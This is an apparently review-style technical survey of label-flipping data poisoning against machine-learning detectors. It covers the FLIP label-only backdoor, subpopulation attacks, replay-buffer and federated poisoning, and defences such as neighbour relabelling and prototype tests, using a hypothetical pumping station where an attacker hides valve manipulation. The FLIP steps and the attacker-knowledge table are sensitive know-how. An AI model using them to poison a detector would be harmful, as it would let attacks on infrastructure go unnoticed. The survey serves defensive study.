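The attacker first picks a group of examples, using one of two methods. *FeatureMatch* selects examples that share a known property, such as a person's age bracket. *ClusterMatch* finds groups that a model already tends to separate. To do this, the attacker trains a neural network on their own data, records the numbers from its last internal layer for each example, and runs a clustering program that uses them to sort the examples into, say, 100 groups. With either method, the attacker then gives examples from the chosen group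 the same wrong label and adds them to the training data.

In one test, Jagielski and colleagues trained a large neural network on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each group of images they attacked, they added roughly as many falsely labeled images as the group already contained. In the five worst-hit groups, adding about 180 images per group raised the error rate by an average of 61.6 percentage points. The error rate on other images rose by about 1.3 points.

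Those figures are for the groups, out of 100, where the attack worked best. An attacker who can choose any vulnerable group might get such results, but one who needs to hide valve manipulation has to target those examples whether or not they form a vulnerable group. FeatureMatch is closer to the second case, and it was usually weaker than ClusterMatch. On census data, with twice as many false examples as group members, FeatureMatch raised the error rate of the five worst-hit groups by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 36.7 for ClusterMatch. Even with that many false examples, no group in any of the experiments had every example misclassified.

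Adding false examples also takes more changes than flipping existing labels. If the station's detector followed the majority label among all valve windows, an attacker would need to add 51 windows labelled "normal" to outnumber the 50 correct ones. An attacker who could edit stored labels would need to flip only 26, because each flip removes a correct label and adds a false one.

### A backdoor made only of labels

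A backdoor lets the attacker choose, after training, which inputs the detector will get wrong. The usual way to create one is to add a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training images and change their labels to the attacker's chosen class, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. An attacker who can't alter the images would seem unable to create a backdoor, because the trigger never appears in the training data.

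Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by changing only the training labels. Their method, FLIP, chooses false labels for clean images so that training on them moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on images with the trigger would. In their main example, the attacker wants the model to classify pictures of trucks as deer when they contain the trigger, a faint wave pattern across the whole image.

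The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains *expert models* on a private copy of the data, to which they have added truck images with the trigger, labelled "deer". These models have an ordinary backdoor. The attacker saves their weights at many points during training.
2. The attacker gives every clean image a *soft label*, a set of adjustable probabilities for the ten classes. Starting from one of the saved sets of weights, they take one training step on the expert's data and a separate step on clean images with the soft labels. They adjust the soft labels to bring the two results closer together, and repeat this from other saved points.
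3. The attacker converts the soft labels into ordinary ones. Each image gets a score, which is the score of its highest-rated wrong class minus that of its true class. The attacker flips the images with the highest scores, giving each one its highest-rated wrong label.

The second step minimises this quantity:

‖θ(expert) − θ(labels)‖² / ‖θ(expert) − θ(start)‖²

θ(start) is the saved set of weights, θ(expert) is the set after the step on the expert's data, and θ(labels) is the set after the step with soft labels. If the quantity were zero at every step, training on clean images with these soft labels would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. The attacker considers one training step at a time, which avoids retraining a whole model for every candidate set of flips.

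When 300 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels were flipped, the model classified 54.9% of triggered trucks as deer. With 1,000 flips, it classified 99.4% as deer. Installing the backdoor by flipping random trucks to "deer" took roughly ten times as many false labels. Choosing the images that most resembled the trigger worked no better than choosing at random, so a person probably couldn't pick these flips by eye.

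*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced the attack by flipping 1,500 labels, or 3% of the total. The attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered truck images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. Most of the flips (1,297) were on trucks, so about a quarter of CIFAR-10's 5,000 truck training images had false labels. Checking a few dozen trucks by hand would almost certainly have revealed a problem. Dey and Islam also tested automated audits that find many of the flips.

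FLIP's success rate varies with the trigger. Jha and colleagues reached 29.9% success with 1,500 flips when the trigger changed only three pixels. They reported 99.9% for a trigger with a small patch in each corner. Dey and Islam got 32.4% with a patch in one corner, but that result isn't directly comparable with the 99.9%.

A variant of the attack applies when another model supplies the labels. In *knowledge distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on labels from a "teacher" model. An ordinary backdoor in the teacher barely transfers, because the student trains only on clean images. In one test by Jha and colleagues, the trigger worked 99.9% of the time on the teacher and 0.2% on the student. They could transfer the backdoor reliably by giving the student specially designed soft labels, which assign a probability to each class. If a team trains a detector on another model's probabilities,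 whoever controls that model has more freedom than an ordinary labeller, because they can spread the false information across many slightly altered labels.

These FLIP experiments all used images, and sensor data might make the attack easier or harder. At the pumping station, the trigger could be a faint ripple in the pressure readings, which the attacker would have to add during a live attack. Converting the readings into features might remove that ripple or make it stand out. Labels would also be harder to flip one at a time, because an attack log assigns the same label to a whole run of consecutive windows. An attacker could flip single windows by editing the label file instead of the log, but this would leave isolated "normal" windows in the middle of attacks.

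### What the attacker has to know

More precise methods generally require more information, although the subpopulation attack is an exception because it doesn't need the actual training data.

| Method | What the attacker needs to know or have |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Nothing about the detector |
| One-way flips | What each label means |
| Greedy flips or ALFA | The training data, features and learning method |
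| Flips among nearest neighbours | The stored windows, how the detector measures similarity, and what the live window will look like |
| Subpopulation attack | Separate data of the same kind, and a way to recognise the group |
| FLIP | Most of the training data, a suitable trigger, and a way to add it to live inputs |

Paudice and colleagues assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge so they can find out how bad an attack could be, though they call this assumption unrealistic. A real attacker would more likely use a substitute model to choose which labels to flip, and hope the same flips also work on the real model.

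The evidence on whether flips chosen using one model work against another is mixed. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* reports that a 2017 method for choosing flips worked against several kinds of linear model whose details the attacker didn't know. FLIP also transferred well between similar networks. With 1,500 flips, labels designed on ResNet-32 gave 98% success against the related ResNet-18, compared with 82.4% for labels designed on ResNet-18 itself. But when Jha and colleagues designed labels on a small network and tested them on a large, pretrained vision transformer, a very different kind of model, success fell to 40%.

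The subpopulation attack lost more of its effect when Jagielski and colleagues used a different network from the victim's to choose the groups. The average damage to the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups fell from 61.6 to 15.7 percentage points. The two networks presumably grouped the images differently, so the false examples no longer formed a compact group for the victim's model to learn.

For FLIP, knowing the training images generally mattered more than knowing the type of model. If the same is true of sensor data, an attacker with a stolen copy of the pumping station's dataset would have the most useful information. But they could still be wrong about which features the detector uses. If the attacker's substitute model used ten-second windows and the station's detector used two-second ones, labels flipped to mislead the substitute might have little effect on the detector.

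## Measured effects on detectors trained on sensor data

Most experiments on sensor data have flipped labels at random, which is the crudest way of choosing which ones to falsify. Two of these experiments used readings from physical sensors, one from phones and one from vehicles, while the rest mostly used records of network traffic. Their results vary widely. Flipping 20% of the labels cut the accuracy of one random forest (a detector that takes a vote among many decision trees) to 45% but left another's at 99.8%. Some of that difference comes from the detectors and the data, but some seems to come from how the researchers scored the detectors.

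### Detectors trained once

Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022), in *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, used the UCI dataset, recorded from phones worn at the waist by 30 volunteers during activities such as walking and sitting. They considered a developer who collects such recordings through an app, where any contributor can attach false labels to their own readings. An attacker might label falls as sitting down, so that a system meant to call an ambulance after a fall fails to do so.

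Their experiment was less specific. They gave a random wrong activity label to between 1% and 30% of the training windows, chosen at random. They had designed a search for the most harmful set of label changes, but stopped it after one draw to save time, so there was effectively no search. They trained four models with standard settings, including XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They then tested a repair that replaces a contributed label with the most common label among the nine most similar windows in a trusted set. The table gives accuracy before and after the repair.

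| Labels flipped | Neural network | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| 1% | 93% → 94% | 83% → 85% | 92% → 92% | 93% → 94% |
| 5% | 77% → 93% | 65% → 85% | 84% → 92% | 83% → 93% |
| 10% | 71% → 93% | 63% → 83% | 80% → 91% | 80% → 92% |
| 15% | 39% → 91% | 35% → 84% | 56% → 89% | 55% → 90% |
| 30% | 19% → 89% | 18% → 82% | 27% → 88% | 27% → 88% |

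This is a much steeper fall than random flips should cause. With six activities, the right label remains the most common until more than five-sixths of the labels are false, so a model that averages over similar windows should lose very little accuracy. A model that memorised every false label would do worse, but would still score about 80% if it started at 94%.

Shahid and colleagues describe the scores as accuracy on the poisoned dataset, which leaves it unclear whether the test labels were true. If they had flipped 15% of the test labels too, an undamaged neural network would again score about 80%, and one that had memorised the false training labels would score about 68%, both well above 39%.

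Accuracy also drops suddenly between 10% and 15% false labels. The neural network loses six percentage points when false labels rise from 5% to 10%, but 32 at the next step. All four models lose at least 24 points at that step, which suggests a problem with the 15% dataset rather than with any one model. A programming mistake might have corrupted more of the data than intended, though this is speculation. By 30%, the neural network and the decision tree do little better than random guessing among six activities.

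It's also hard to tell how useful the repair is. As Shahid and colleagues describe it, the repair ignores the contributed label, so the result shouldn't depend on how many of those labels were false. But the neural network's repaired accuracy falls from 94% to 89% as the flips increase. That would make sense if the program had replaced only the flipped labels, which would mean it had been given a record of which ones were false. The trusted windows alone were also enough to predict labels with more than 90% accuracy, even when they made up only 5% of the data. A developer with such a good trusted set would have little need for contributors' labels, though they would still need the readings.

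### Were the test labels true?

False test labels better explain another set of results. Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2023) trained a neural network on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, in *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*. Each record is a *flow*, a summary of one exchange between two computers, and is labeled either "benign" or as one of 14 kinds of attack. They flipped between 10% and 70% of the labels at random and ran each label-flipping attack ten times. They got similar results when they repeated the experiments on a newer dataset of the same kind.

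Average accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 fell almost linearly, from 98% with no labels flipped to 29% with 70% flipped. At each step, it was very close to the original accuracy multiplied by the share of labels left unflipped. A detector trained on unflipped labels would get the same scores if the researchers tested it against labels flipped at the same rate.

A detector that had memorised the false training labels would also produce a straight line, even when tested against true labels, so accuracy can't settle the question. Recall helps more, because a memorising detector should have kept about nine-tenths of its recall when 10% of the labels were flipped. Averaged over the classes, recall should then have fallen from 88% to about 79%, but it fell to 38%.

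Flipped test labels would account for most of that drop. Benign flows outnumber 11 of the 14 attack classes by more than 200 to one, so when a tenth of them get random attack labels, they outnumber the genuine attacks in those classes. Given the class sizes that Mohammadian and colleagues list, a detector that classified every flow correctly would appear to have an average recall of about 33% when scored against those labels. When they changed the mix so that attacks made up 80% of the data, the reported recall was 56%, and the same calculation gives about 49%. The match isn't exact, but it's much closer than it would be with unflipped test labels. They describe flipping only training labels, so if the test labels changed too, it was probably by accident, perhaps because a program flipped the labels before splitting the data.

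A study of connected vehicles may have the same problem. *LFD-IDS* (Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli, 2025) used tyre temperatures, tyre pressures and GPS positions that a fleet of vehicles sends to a cloud server. Earlier researchers had created the attacks in this dataset by altering some normal readings, for example by pushing a pressure far outside its usual range, and had labelled the altered readings "attack".

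Pooranian and colleagues drew random samples from the training data, flipped 30%, 40% or 50% of the labels in each sample, trained a small neural network on each and combined the results. They present this as two attacks, named after bootstrapping and bagging, but publish the same steps for both. In the bootstrapping version, test accuracy fell from 99.96% to 67.26% with 30% of the labels flipped and to 51.09% with 50% flipped. They report the same figures for accuracy on the training data, which contained the flipped labels.

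The table compares each detector's reported accuracy with the accuracy it would have had if the attack had not harmed it and the test labels had been flipped at the same rate.

| Data and share of labels flipped | Reported accuracy | Undamaged detector, flipped test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, 10% | 88.1% | 88.3% |
| Network traffic, 40% | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| Network traffic, 70% | 29.3% | 29.4% |
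| Vehicle sensors, 30% | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Vehicle sensors, 50% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Phone motion (neural network), 15% | 39% | 80% |
| Phone motion (neural network), 30% | 19% | 66% |

The result with 50% of the vehicle labels falsified could be genuine, because randomly flipping half the labels in a two-class problem leaves them with no information about the right answer, and any detector trained on them can only guess. The result with 30% falsified is more doubtful, because most of the labels are still right.

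Pooranian and colleagues also report that the share of attacks the detector missed rose from 2.60% with no label attack to 54.42% with half the labels flipped. Operators would care more about this share than about accuracy. However, the 2.60% figure conflicts with the paper's reported recall of above 99.9% without the label attack, which means that the detector missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks.

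The repair method sorts the readings into two clusters and corrects the labels to match. It brought accuracy back above 99.8%, even when half the labels were false. Since those labels contained no information, the method must have relied on the readings alone. This worked because the artificial attacks were obvious outliers. Valve manipulation that resembles routine maintenance at the pumping station would probably not form its own cluster.

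### Which kinds of model held up best

In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of models. They trained logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees (the family that includes XGBoost) on three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. They then poisoned the data by flipping labels and by three methods that altered or added feature values. Label flipping did the most damage, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network were affected most.

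The paper doesn't state how many labels were flipped, so readers can't judge whether a 40% loss is large for the effort. One of the datasets also looks incomplete. It has 1,048,575 records, exactly the number that fit in an Excel sheet below a header row, so a spreadsheet program may have cut off the rest. If so, the order of the original file determined which attacks remained in the dataset.

Before poisoning, their random forest had 99.29% accuracy on that dataset but an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 74.24%. The wide gap suggests that the forest was already doing badly on some of the rarer classes, so accuracy alone can be misleading.

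The ranking of the models is more useful than the size of their losses because all four were trained on the same false labels. It also agrees with the wearable study, where the random forest and XGBoost outperformed the neural network and the single decision tree at every budget from 5% up. In Lan and colleagues' malware experiments, a tree-based detector also performed much better with random false labels than a neural network did. Combining many trees probably helps because a false label that affects some trees may not affect the others.

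Random forests' advantage under random label flips may not extend to flips that an attacker chooses. When Lan and colleagues planted five false variants of TikTok, random forests flagged the genuine app more often than the neural network did.

### False labels in a replay buffer

Every detector trained on a file learns from the false labels in it. Many detectors, however, update on new records instead of retraining from scratch. A neural network that trains only on new attacks tends to lose the ability to recognise old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is a *replay buffer*, a small store of old records and their labels that the program mixes into every update. If an attacker falsifies a label in the buffer, the detector trains on it at each update until the program replaces that record.

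In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight classes of traffic from CIC-IDS2017. The classes arrived in four stages, two at a time, and benign traffic appeared only in the first stage. After each stage, the program saved 1%, 5% or 10% of the flows in each class. The attacker then gave every saved flow a random wrong label.

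The detector's final accuracy was 99.95% with a clean buffer but only 0.53% with a falsified one, even when that buffer held just 1% of the flows. A detector with no buffer scored 0.52%. The two attack classes in the last stage make up 0.52% of the test data, so the detectors with a falsified buffer or no buffer apparently got those classes right and almost everything else wrong.

The 1% figure is the size of the buffer, and the share of false labels behind the collapse was much larger. By the last stage, the buffer held about 6,800 old flows, all with false labels, and the detector trained on them alongside about 3,500 new flows with true labels. About two-thirds of the labels in that update were therefore false, including every label for the six older classes.

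Ariffin and colleagues consider this arrangement unrealistic because a working detector receives benign traffic every day. In a second version of their experiment, benign traffic returned at every stage, and a detector with no buffer still finished with 77% accuracy. False labels on stored benign flows would presumably do much less harm in that version, because the detector would also train on correctly labeled new ones, but Ariffin and colleagues didn't test the attack there.

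Old attacks may not return for years, however, and the buffer might then hold the only examples of them used in later updates. If the pumping station kept 10% of its windows, the buffer would contain about five of the 50 windows of valve manipulation. An attacker who flipped those five labels would falsify every example of valve manipulation used in later updates. The overall scores would probably still look fine, because nearly 1,000 other stored windows would keep their true labels. This attack would need far fewer flips than one on the full training file, but it would work only if the updates erased what the detector had learned from the original 50 windows.

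Ariffin and colleagues also planted a backdoor in the buffer. The trigger was an unusual pattern in packet timing, which an attacker can produce by sending traffic at a chosen pace. The stored examples with the trigger had the label "benign". Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but the researchers estimated that at least 95% of attack flows with the trigger then passed as benign.

That estimate is rough. In three of the nine measurements it is between 150% and 220%, which is impossible for a share of flows. Ariffin and colleagues attribute this to small samples and to triggers left over from earlier rounds. The paper also describes both changing the labels of stored attacks and adding the trigger to truly benign flows, so it's unclear which they did. If they only added the trigger to benign flows, the buffer contained no false labels, and this was clean-label poisoning.

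### A participant that flips its own labels

In *federated learning*, several organisations train a shared detector without showing one another their records. Each trains a model on its own data and sends the model, or changes to it, to a server that combines the contributions. A dishonest participant can keep its false labels on its own computers, where nobody else can inspect them, and still send the server a model trained on them.

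The damage depends on how the server combines the models. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) divided CIC-IDS2017 among three simulated participants. Each trained a random forest of 100 trees to separate attacks from benign traffic, and the server pooled all 300 trees and took a majority vote. One participant flipped up to 60% of its labels at random.

| Labels flipped by one participant | Accuracy of its own forest | Accuracy of the pooled forest |
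|---|---|---|
| None | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The pooled forest hardly changed because only 100 of its 300 trees were the attacker's. Even if all 100 misclassified a flow, about a quarter of the other 200 would have to make the same mistake to change the result.

The attacker's own forest also did well with 20% and 40% of its labels flipped, as expected, because most of the labels were still true and the trees average over similar flows. This makes the wearable study's results seem even stranger, because its random forest fell to 45% accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped, and random flips among six activities should be easier to average out than flips between two classes.

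The figure for 60% is hard to explain, because most of the attacker's labels should be false. Flipping 60% of two-class labels is the same as flipping them all and then flipping 40% back. The forest should therefore give the opposite answers to the one trained with 40% flipped, and get only about 2% of flows right. The program may have picked some records more than once. In that case, it would have reached only about 45% of the records, and most labels would still have been true. Muallem and colleagues ran only one simulation, so this explanation can't be checked against repeat runs.

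One proposed defence uses the attacker's loss of accuracy as an alarm. If the server tested each participant's model on a shared set of records, a participant that had flipped 40% of its labels would stand out. The test wouldn't catch a more careful attacker. If a pumping station's owner shared a detector with other water companies and one of them relabelled only the records of valve manipulation, that company's model might lose only half a percentage point of accuracy on similar data.

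The majority vote also protects only against false labels for attacks that the honest participants have seen. Muallem and colleagues sent 60% of each kind of attack to one participant and shared out the remaining 40%, so honest participants had some examples. If the dishonest water company were the only one with records of valve manipulation, the trees trained on honest participants' data would have no examples of it to learn from, and could hardly outvote the trees trained on false labels.

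Many federated systems average the weights of the participants' models instead of pooling trees. Every participant starts the next round of training from the averaged model, so one participant's false labels also affect the honest participants' models. Muallem and colleagues expect false labels to do more damage under averaging but haven't yet tested this.

Other federated studies report quite different results. *Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023) reports that identifying the anomalous participants raised accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 from 84.3% to 97.1%, so the false labels had presumably done considerable harm. Nowroozi (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, found that label flipping had no significant effect on the server's accuracy and was easy for the server to detect, whereas poisoned features did subtler damage.

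In a systematic study, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) found that the effects of label flipping ranged from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the training settings and the dataset. They also found the attack difficult to counter when participants hold different kinds of data. Such differences are likely to be common in practice, since organizations such as water companies and hospitals face different traffic. A single federated experiment is therefore weak evidence about how another system would respond.

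### Detectors that learn from a stream

A streaming detector learns from each record as it arrives and needn't store it. If the record isn't stored, operators can't go back and correct a false label, although later true labels may gradually outweigh it. Many streaming systems also watch for *drift*, a change in the data that makes the detector's errors more frequent, and replace part of the model when they find it. A correct prediction counts as an error if the label is false, so an attacker could use false labels to trigger the replacement of parts that were working well.

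Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested five streaming detectors on IoTID20, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, with 0%, 40% or 100% of the training labels flipped.

| Streaming detector | Accuracy, no flips | 40% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% |
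| Streaming random patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |

A program that ignored the features and always gave the more common label would produce the same figures as the two Hoeffding trees, which are decision trees that grow as records arrive. Their high scores with 40% of the labels flipped therefore may not show robustness. The program's accuracy would be 94.2% if that label applied to 94.2% of the records, and the reported precision and F1 scores match this too. Flipping 40% of the labels would leave the more common label on about 59% of the records, so the program's answer wouldn't change. Flipping all of them would make the other label more common, and the program's accuracy would drop to 5.8%.

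The adaptive random forest's scores without flips fit the same pattern, and the remaining two detectors were less accurate than always guessing the same label even before the attack. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how false labels affect a working detector. Still, with 40% of labels flipped, the accuracy of the last two fell so far that they were usually wrong, even though most of the labels were true. Drift may be part of the reason. One of the drift alarms that Nwokoye and colleagues tested never went off for leveraging bagging on clean labels, but it went off 15 times with 40% flipped. It also went off 13 times for the Hoeffding tree on clean labels, so an operator couldn't treat an alarm as a sign of an attack.

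Adversarial training, which was also tested as a defence, raised the accuracy of streaming random patches from 5.5% to 90.6% when all the labels were false, but lowered it from 93.6% to 11.2% when they were all true. This may be because the defence adds an extra example to each batch by applying the same attack again, and when there are only two classes, flipping a false label makes it true. The defence would then add true labels to fully flipped data and false labels to clean data. An operator would need to know that nearly every label was false before using it, and in that case could reverse the labels instead.

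### Feedback from people in the building

Some systems ask the people around the sensors for labels. Bugeja and Persson (2022), in *A Data-Centric Anomaly-Based Detection System for Interactive Machine Learning Setups*, built one on a university campus with a camera, a climate sensor and smart lights. It estimates the activity in a room, and people can send a correction such as "silent" or "gathering" from a phone. The system may learn from each correction right away, so one person's false label can change what it reports to everyone else. The harm may be brief if others notice and correct it, but it could last much longer if they trust the system and stop sending corrections.

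Bugeja and Persson tested whether a second program could recognise false feedback, but they didn't measure the harm it causes. They used 600 records, some from the campus and some from a simulator, and poisoned 35% of the training records. The best version of the program, a random forest, was 98% accurate.

This was a fairly easy test. The researchers marked feedback as anomalous according to when it arrived and who sent it. For instance, they marked meetings reported before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m., and updates from anyone but two regular users. The program received the time and the sender's name as inputs, so it mainly had to learn those rules. The researchers had also removed the numerical sensor readings, so the program could not check a label against conditions in the room. If one of the regular users reported "silent" during a noisy meeting at noon, the program would have little basis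 for flagging the report.

### Chosen errors or average accuracy

The percentages in these studies count different things, so a smaller one doesn't necessarily mean a cheaper attack.

| Study | What the percentage counts | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shahid and colleagues | Training windows outside the trusted set | Overall accuracy |
| Mohammadian and colleagues | Labels in each class | Overall accuracy, and averages over classes |
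| Pooranian and colleagues | Labels in each random sample of the training data | Overall scores, and the share of attacks missed |
| Wulnye and colleagues | Not stated | Overall scores |
| Ariffin and colleagues | Flows kept in the buffer, all with false labels | Overall scores; for the backdoor, also attacks passed as benign |
| Muallem and colleagues | One participant's labels | Overall scores |
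| Nwokoye and colleagues | Labels in the training stream | Overall scores |
| Bugeja and Persson | Poisoned training records | Detection of false feedback |

One of the three participants in the federated forest flipped 60% of its labels, which would be 20% of all the labels if the participants held equal amounts of data. The pooled forest was unaffected, even though 20% is more than the 15% that supposedly ruined the wearable detector. However, this is weak evidence about which system is safer, because the wearable developer had no separate models trained on clean labels to pool.

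Only one of the 11 studies, by Ariffin and colleagues, measured errors the attacker had chosen. It did so in its backdoor experiment, which may not have involved false labels.

Eight other studies judged label flipping by overall scores, so they are evidence about availability attacks. These are the six remaining studies in the table that measured damage, Nowroozi, and *Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection*. Pooranian and colleagues did count missed attacks separately, but their random flips weren't meant to cause misses rather than false alarms. Bugeja and Persson measured no damage to a detector, and Lavaur and colleagues' main finding is about how much the severity varies.

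A more useful experiment on the pumping station would flip only the labels for valve manipulation, then measure recall on that class against true test labels, along with false alarms on everything else. This would require no new equipment and little extra computing time, because researchers could calculate both figures from the predictions they already collect.

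## Finding and correcting false labels

Operators can detect a problem by measuring recall on valve manipulation only if they have true labels to measure against. Otherwise, they have to find the false labels in the training data itself. Many methods flag records whose labels differ from those of similar records. Others compare the sensors, devices or people that the records came from.

### Relabelling a window to match its neighbours

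Paudice and colleagues, who devised the greedy search for harmful flips, also proposed a repair. It treats each training record as follows:

1. Find its k nearest neighbours, which are the k other records with the most similar features.
2. Find the most common label among those neighbours, and the share of them that have it.
3. If that share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the record that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

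The program can repeat these steps until no label changes. The steps don't require true labels, but someone has to choose k and η. Paudice and colleagues set η to 0.5 and chose the k that worked best on 100 trusted examples, which they assumed the attacker couldn't reach. When their greedy attack had flipped 20% of the training labels, the repair brought the classifier's error rate close to its original level on breast-cancer and spam data, and slightly above it on handwritten digits. Larger values of k worked better when many labels had been flipped, and smaller values when few or none had, so a defender without a trusted set has to guess the size of the attack to choose k.

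A trusted set can also supply the neighbours, as in the repair of the wearable data. This keeps false labels out of the vote, but it works badly for rare events. If the pumping station's operators verified 500 of their 10,000 windows at random, only two or three would show valve manipulation. Those two or three would always be outvoted among nine trusted neighbours, so the repair would probably label valve attacks "normal" even if nobody had tampered with the dataset.

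Neighbour votes work well against scattered flips. Suppose an attacker reverses 30% of the station's labels at random, and each window's 11 nearest neighbours truly belong to the same class as the window. The vote gives a window the wrong label only if at least six of the 11 neighbours have false labels, which happens about 8% of the time. One pass would cut the share of false labels from 30% to about 8%. If the attacker had reversed 10% of the labels, almost none would be false after the pass.

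The method fails if the attacker flips the labels of a whole neighbourhood. If all 50 valve-manipulation windows are labelled "normal" and they mostly resemble one another, every vote confirms the false label. If the attacker flips only 40, the repair makes matters worse, because the ten correctly labelled windows are now surrounded by falsely labelled ones and the vote would almost certainly change most or all of them to "normal". Paudice and colleagues left attacks by colluding points to future work. Lan and colleagues suspected the same weakness when 100 variants of TikTok got past a neighbour-based defence.

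Even when flips are random, a rare class's labels can remain unreliable after repair. Abrishami tested the method on 20,000 records of traffic from internet-connected devices, of which only 477 were benign, after flipping what seems to have been 30% of the labels. In an average round, the repair changed about 384 correctly labelled attacks to "benign" and left another 123 attacks with a false "benign" label. This is a big improvement on the nearly 6,000 attacks that the flips would have mislabelled, but on these counts, more than half of the records labelled "benign" after the repair were attacks.

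Abrishami proposed using a decision tree instead. The tree sorts records into groups called leaves, each large enough that a few false labels can't fill one. Records with the minority label in their leaf are suspects. A random forest trained on the other records then votes on the suspects' labels, a security expert reviews the close votes, and the program relabels the rest. This removed up to 98% of randomly placed false labels. The method would miss the false labels if an attacker flipped most of the labels in a leaf, because the correctly labelled records would then be the suspects.

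### One test on four sets of features

Whether two records count as neighbours depends on the features used to compare them. In October 2026, Dey and Islam studied how much the choice of features matters for detecting FLIP, the attack that installs a backdoor by changing only labels. They ran the same tests on different features to look for the attack's 1,500 flipped labels among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels.

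One test scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. The other used *prototypes*, which are the average features of all images with a given label. Its score is

p = (similarity to the closest prototype of any class) − (similarity to the prototype of the assigned label)

An image labelled "cat" that looks more like the average dog than the average cat gets a positive score. False labels also distort the averages, so the version that performed best dropped the 20% of images furthest from each average and then recalculated the averages.

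Dey and Islam took one set of features from the last internal layer of a network trained on the poisoned labels, the layer that several well-known defences use. Two more sets came from the small and large versions of DINOv2, a public image model trained on pictures without labels. The fourth set was a control that no defender would have, taken from a network with the same architecture as the poisoned one but trained on the true labels.

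The table gives results for a backdoor that makes the model classify dogs as cats. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision depends more on the images with the highest scores, and guessing gives about 0.03.

| Source of the features | Neighbour test, AUROC | Neighbour test, average precision | Trimmed prototype test, average precision |
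|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Same network trained on true labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The control shows that features from this kind of network are excellent for finding false labels if the network learned from true labels, which rules out the type of network as the explanation. A network trained on the poisoned labels adjusts its features to fit the false ones, so dogs falsely labeled as cats end up near the real cats.

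A detector with an AUROC of 0.967 can still make many errors in use. When Dey and Islam flagged every image whose label differed from those of most of its neighbours, they flagged 2,728 images and caught 67.7% of the flips, but nearly two-thirds of the flagged labels were true. When they set the cut-off using 1,000 trusted images, they caught 81.9% of the flips if they allowed false alarms on 5% of true labels, but only 38.8% if they allowed 2%.

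A poisoned model retains some evidence of its false labels. Its loss tends to stay higher on examples that were hard to fit, and ranking images by loss gave an AUROC of 0.757. But catching 90% of the flips this way would require deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images, compared with 2,082 for the trimmed prototype test. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) proposes using gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights. It compares each example's gradient with the average pattern for each label. Training shrinks the gradient but leaves its pattern intact, so a dog labelled "cat" may still produce a gradient typical of dogs. An attacker who flipped nearly all of a class would distort those averages too.

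### What happens after retraining

Finding false labels is useful only if it leads to a better model. Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images, retrained the network and measured how often the trigger still worked. They compared the trimmed prototype test on DINOv2 features with SPECTRE, which Jha and colleagues had recommended as a defence against FLIP. SPECTRE estimates how the features of each class normally vary in a network trained on the suspect labels, then deletes the images that depart most from that pattern.

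| Backdoor and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, prototypes | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, prototypes | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The prototype test deleted about 6% of the data and left a safer model than SPECTRE did, though SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class. For the dog-to-cat backdoor, the 24.3% figure overstates the remaining effect, because a network trained on true labels also classified 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats. SPECTRE works better when given the attacker's target class, which a defender wouldn't know.

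The prototype test is also faster. Auditing the labels with it and then training once took about 8% longer than training alone. SPECTRE took twice as long as a single training run, because the defender has to train a network on the suspect labels before looking for the false ones.

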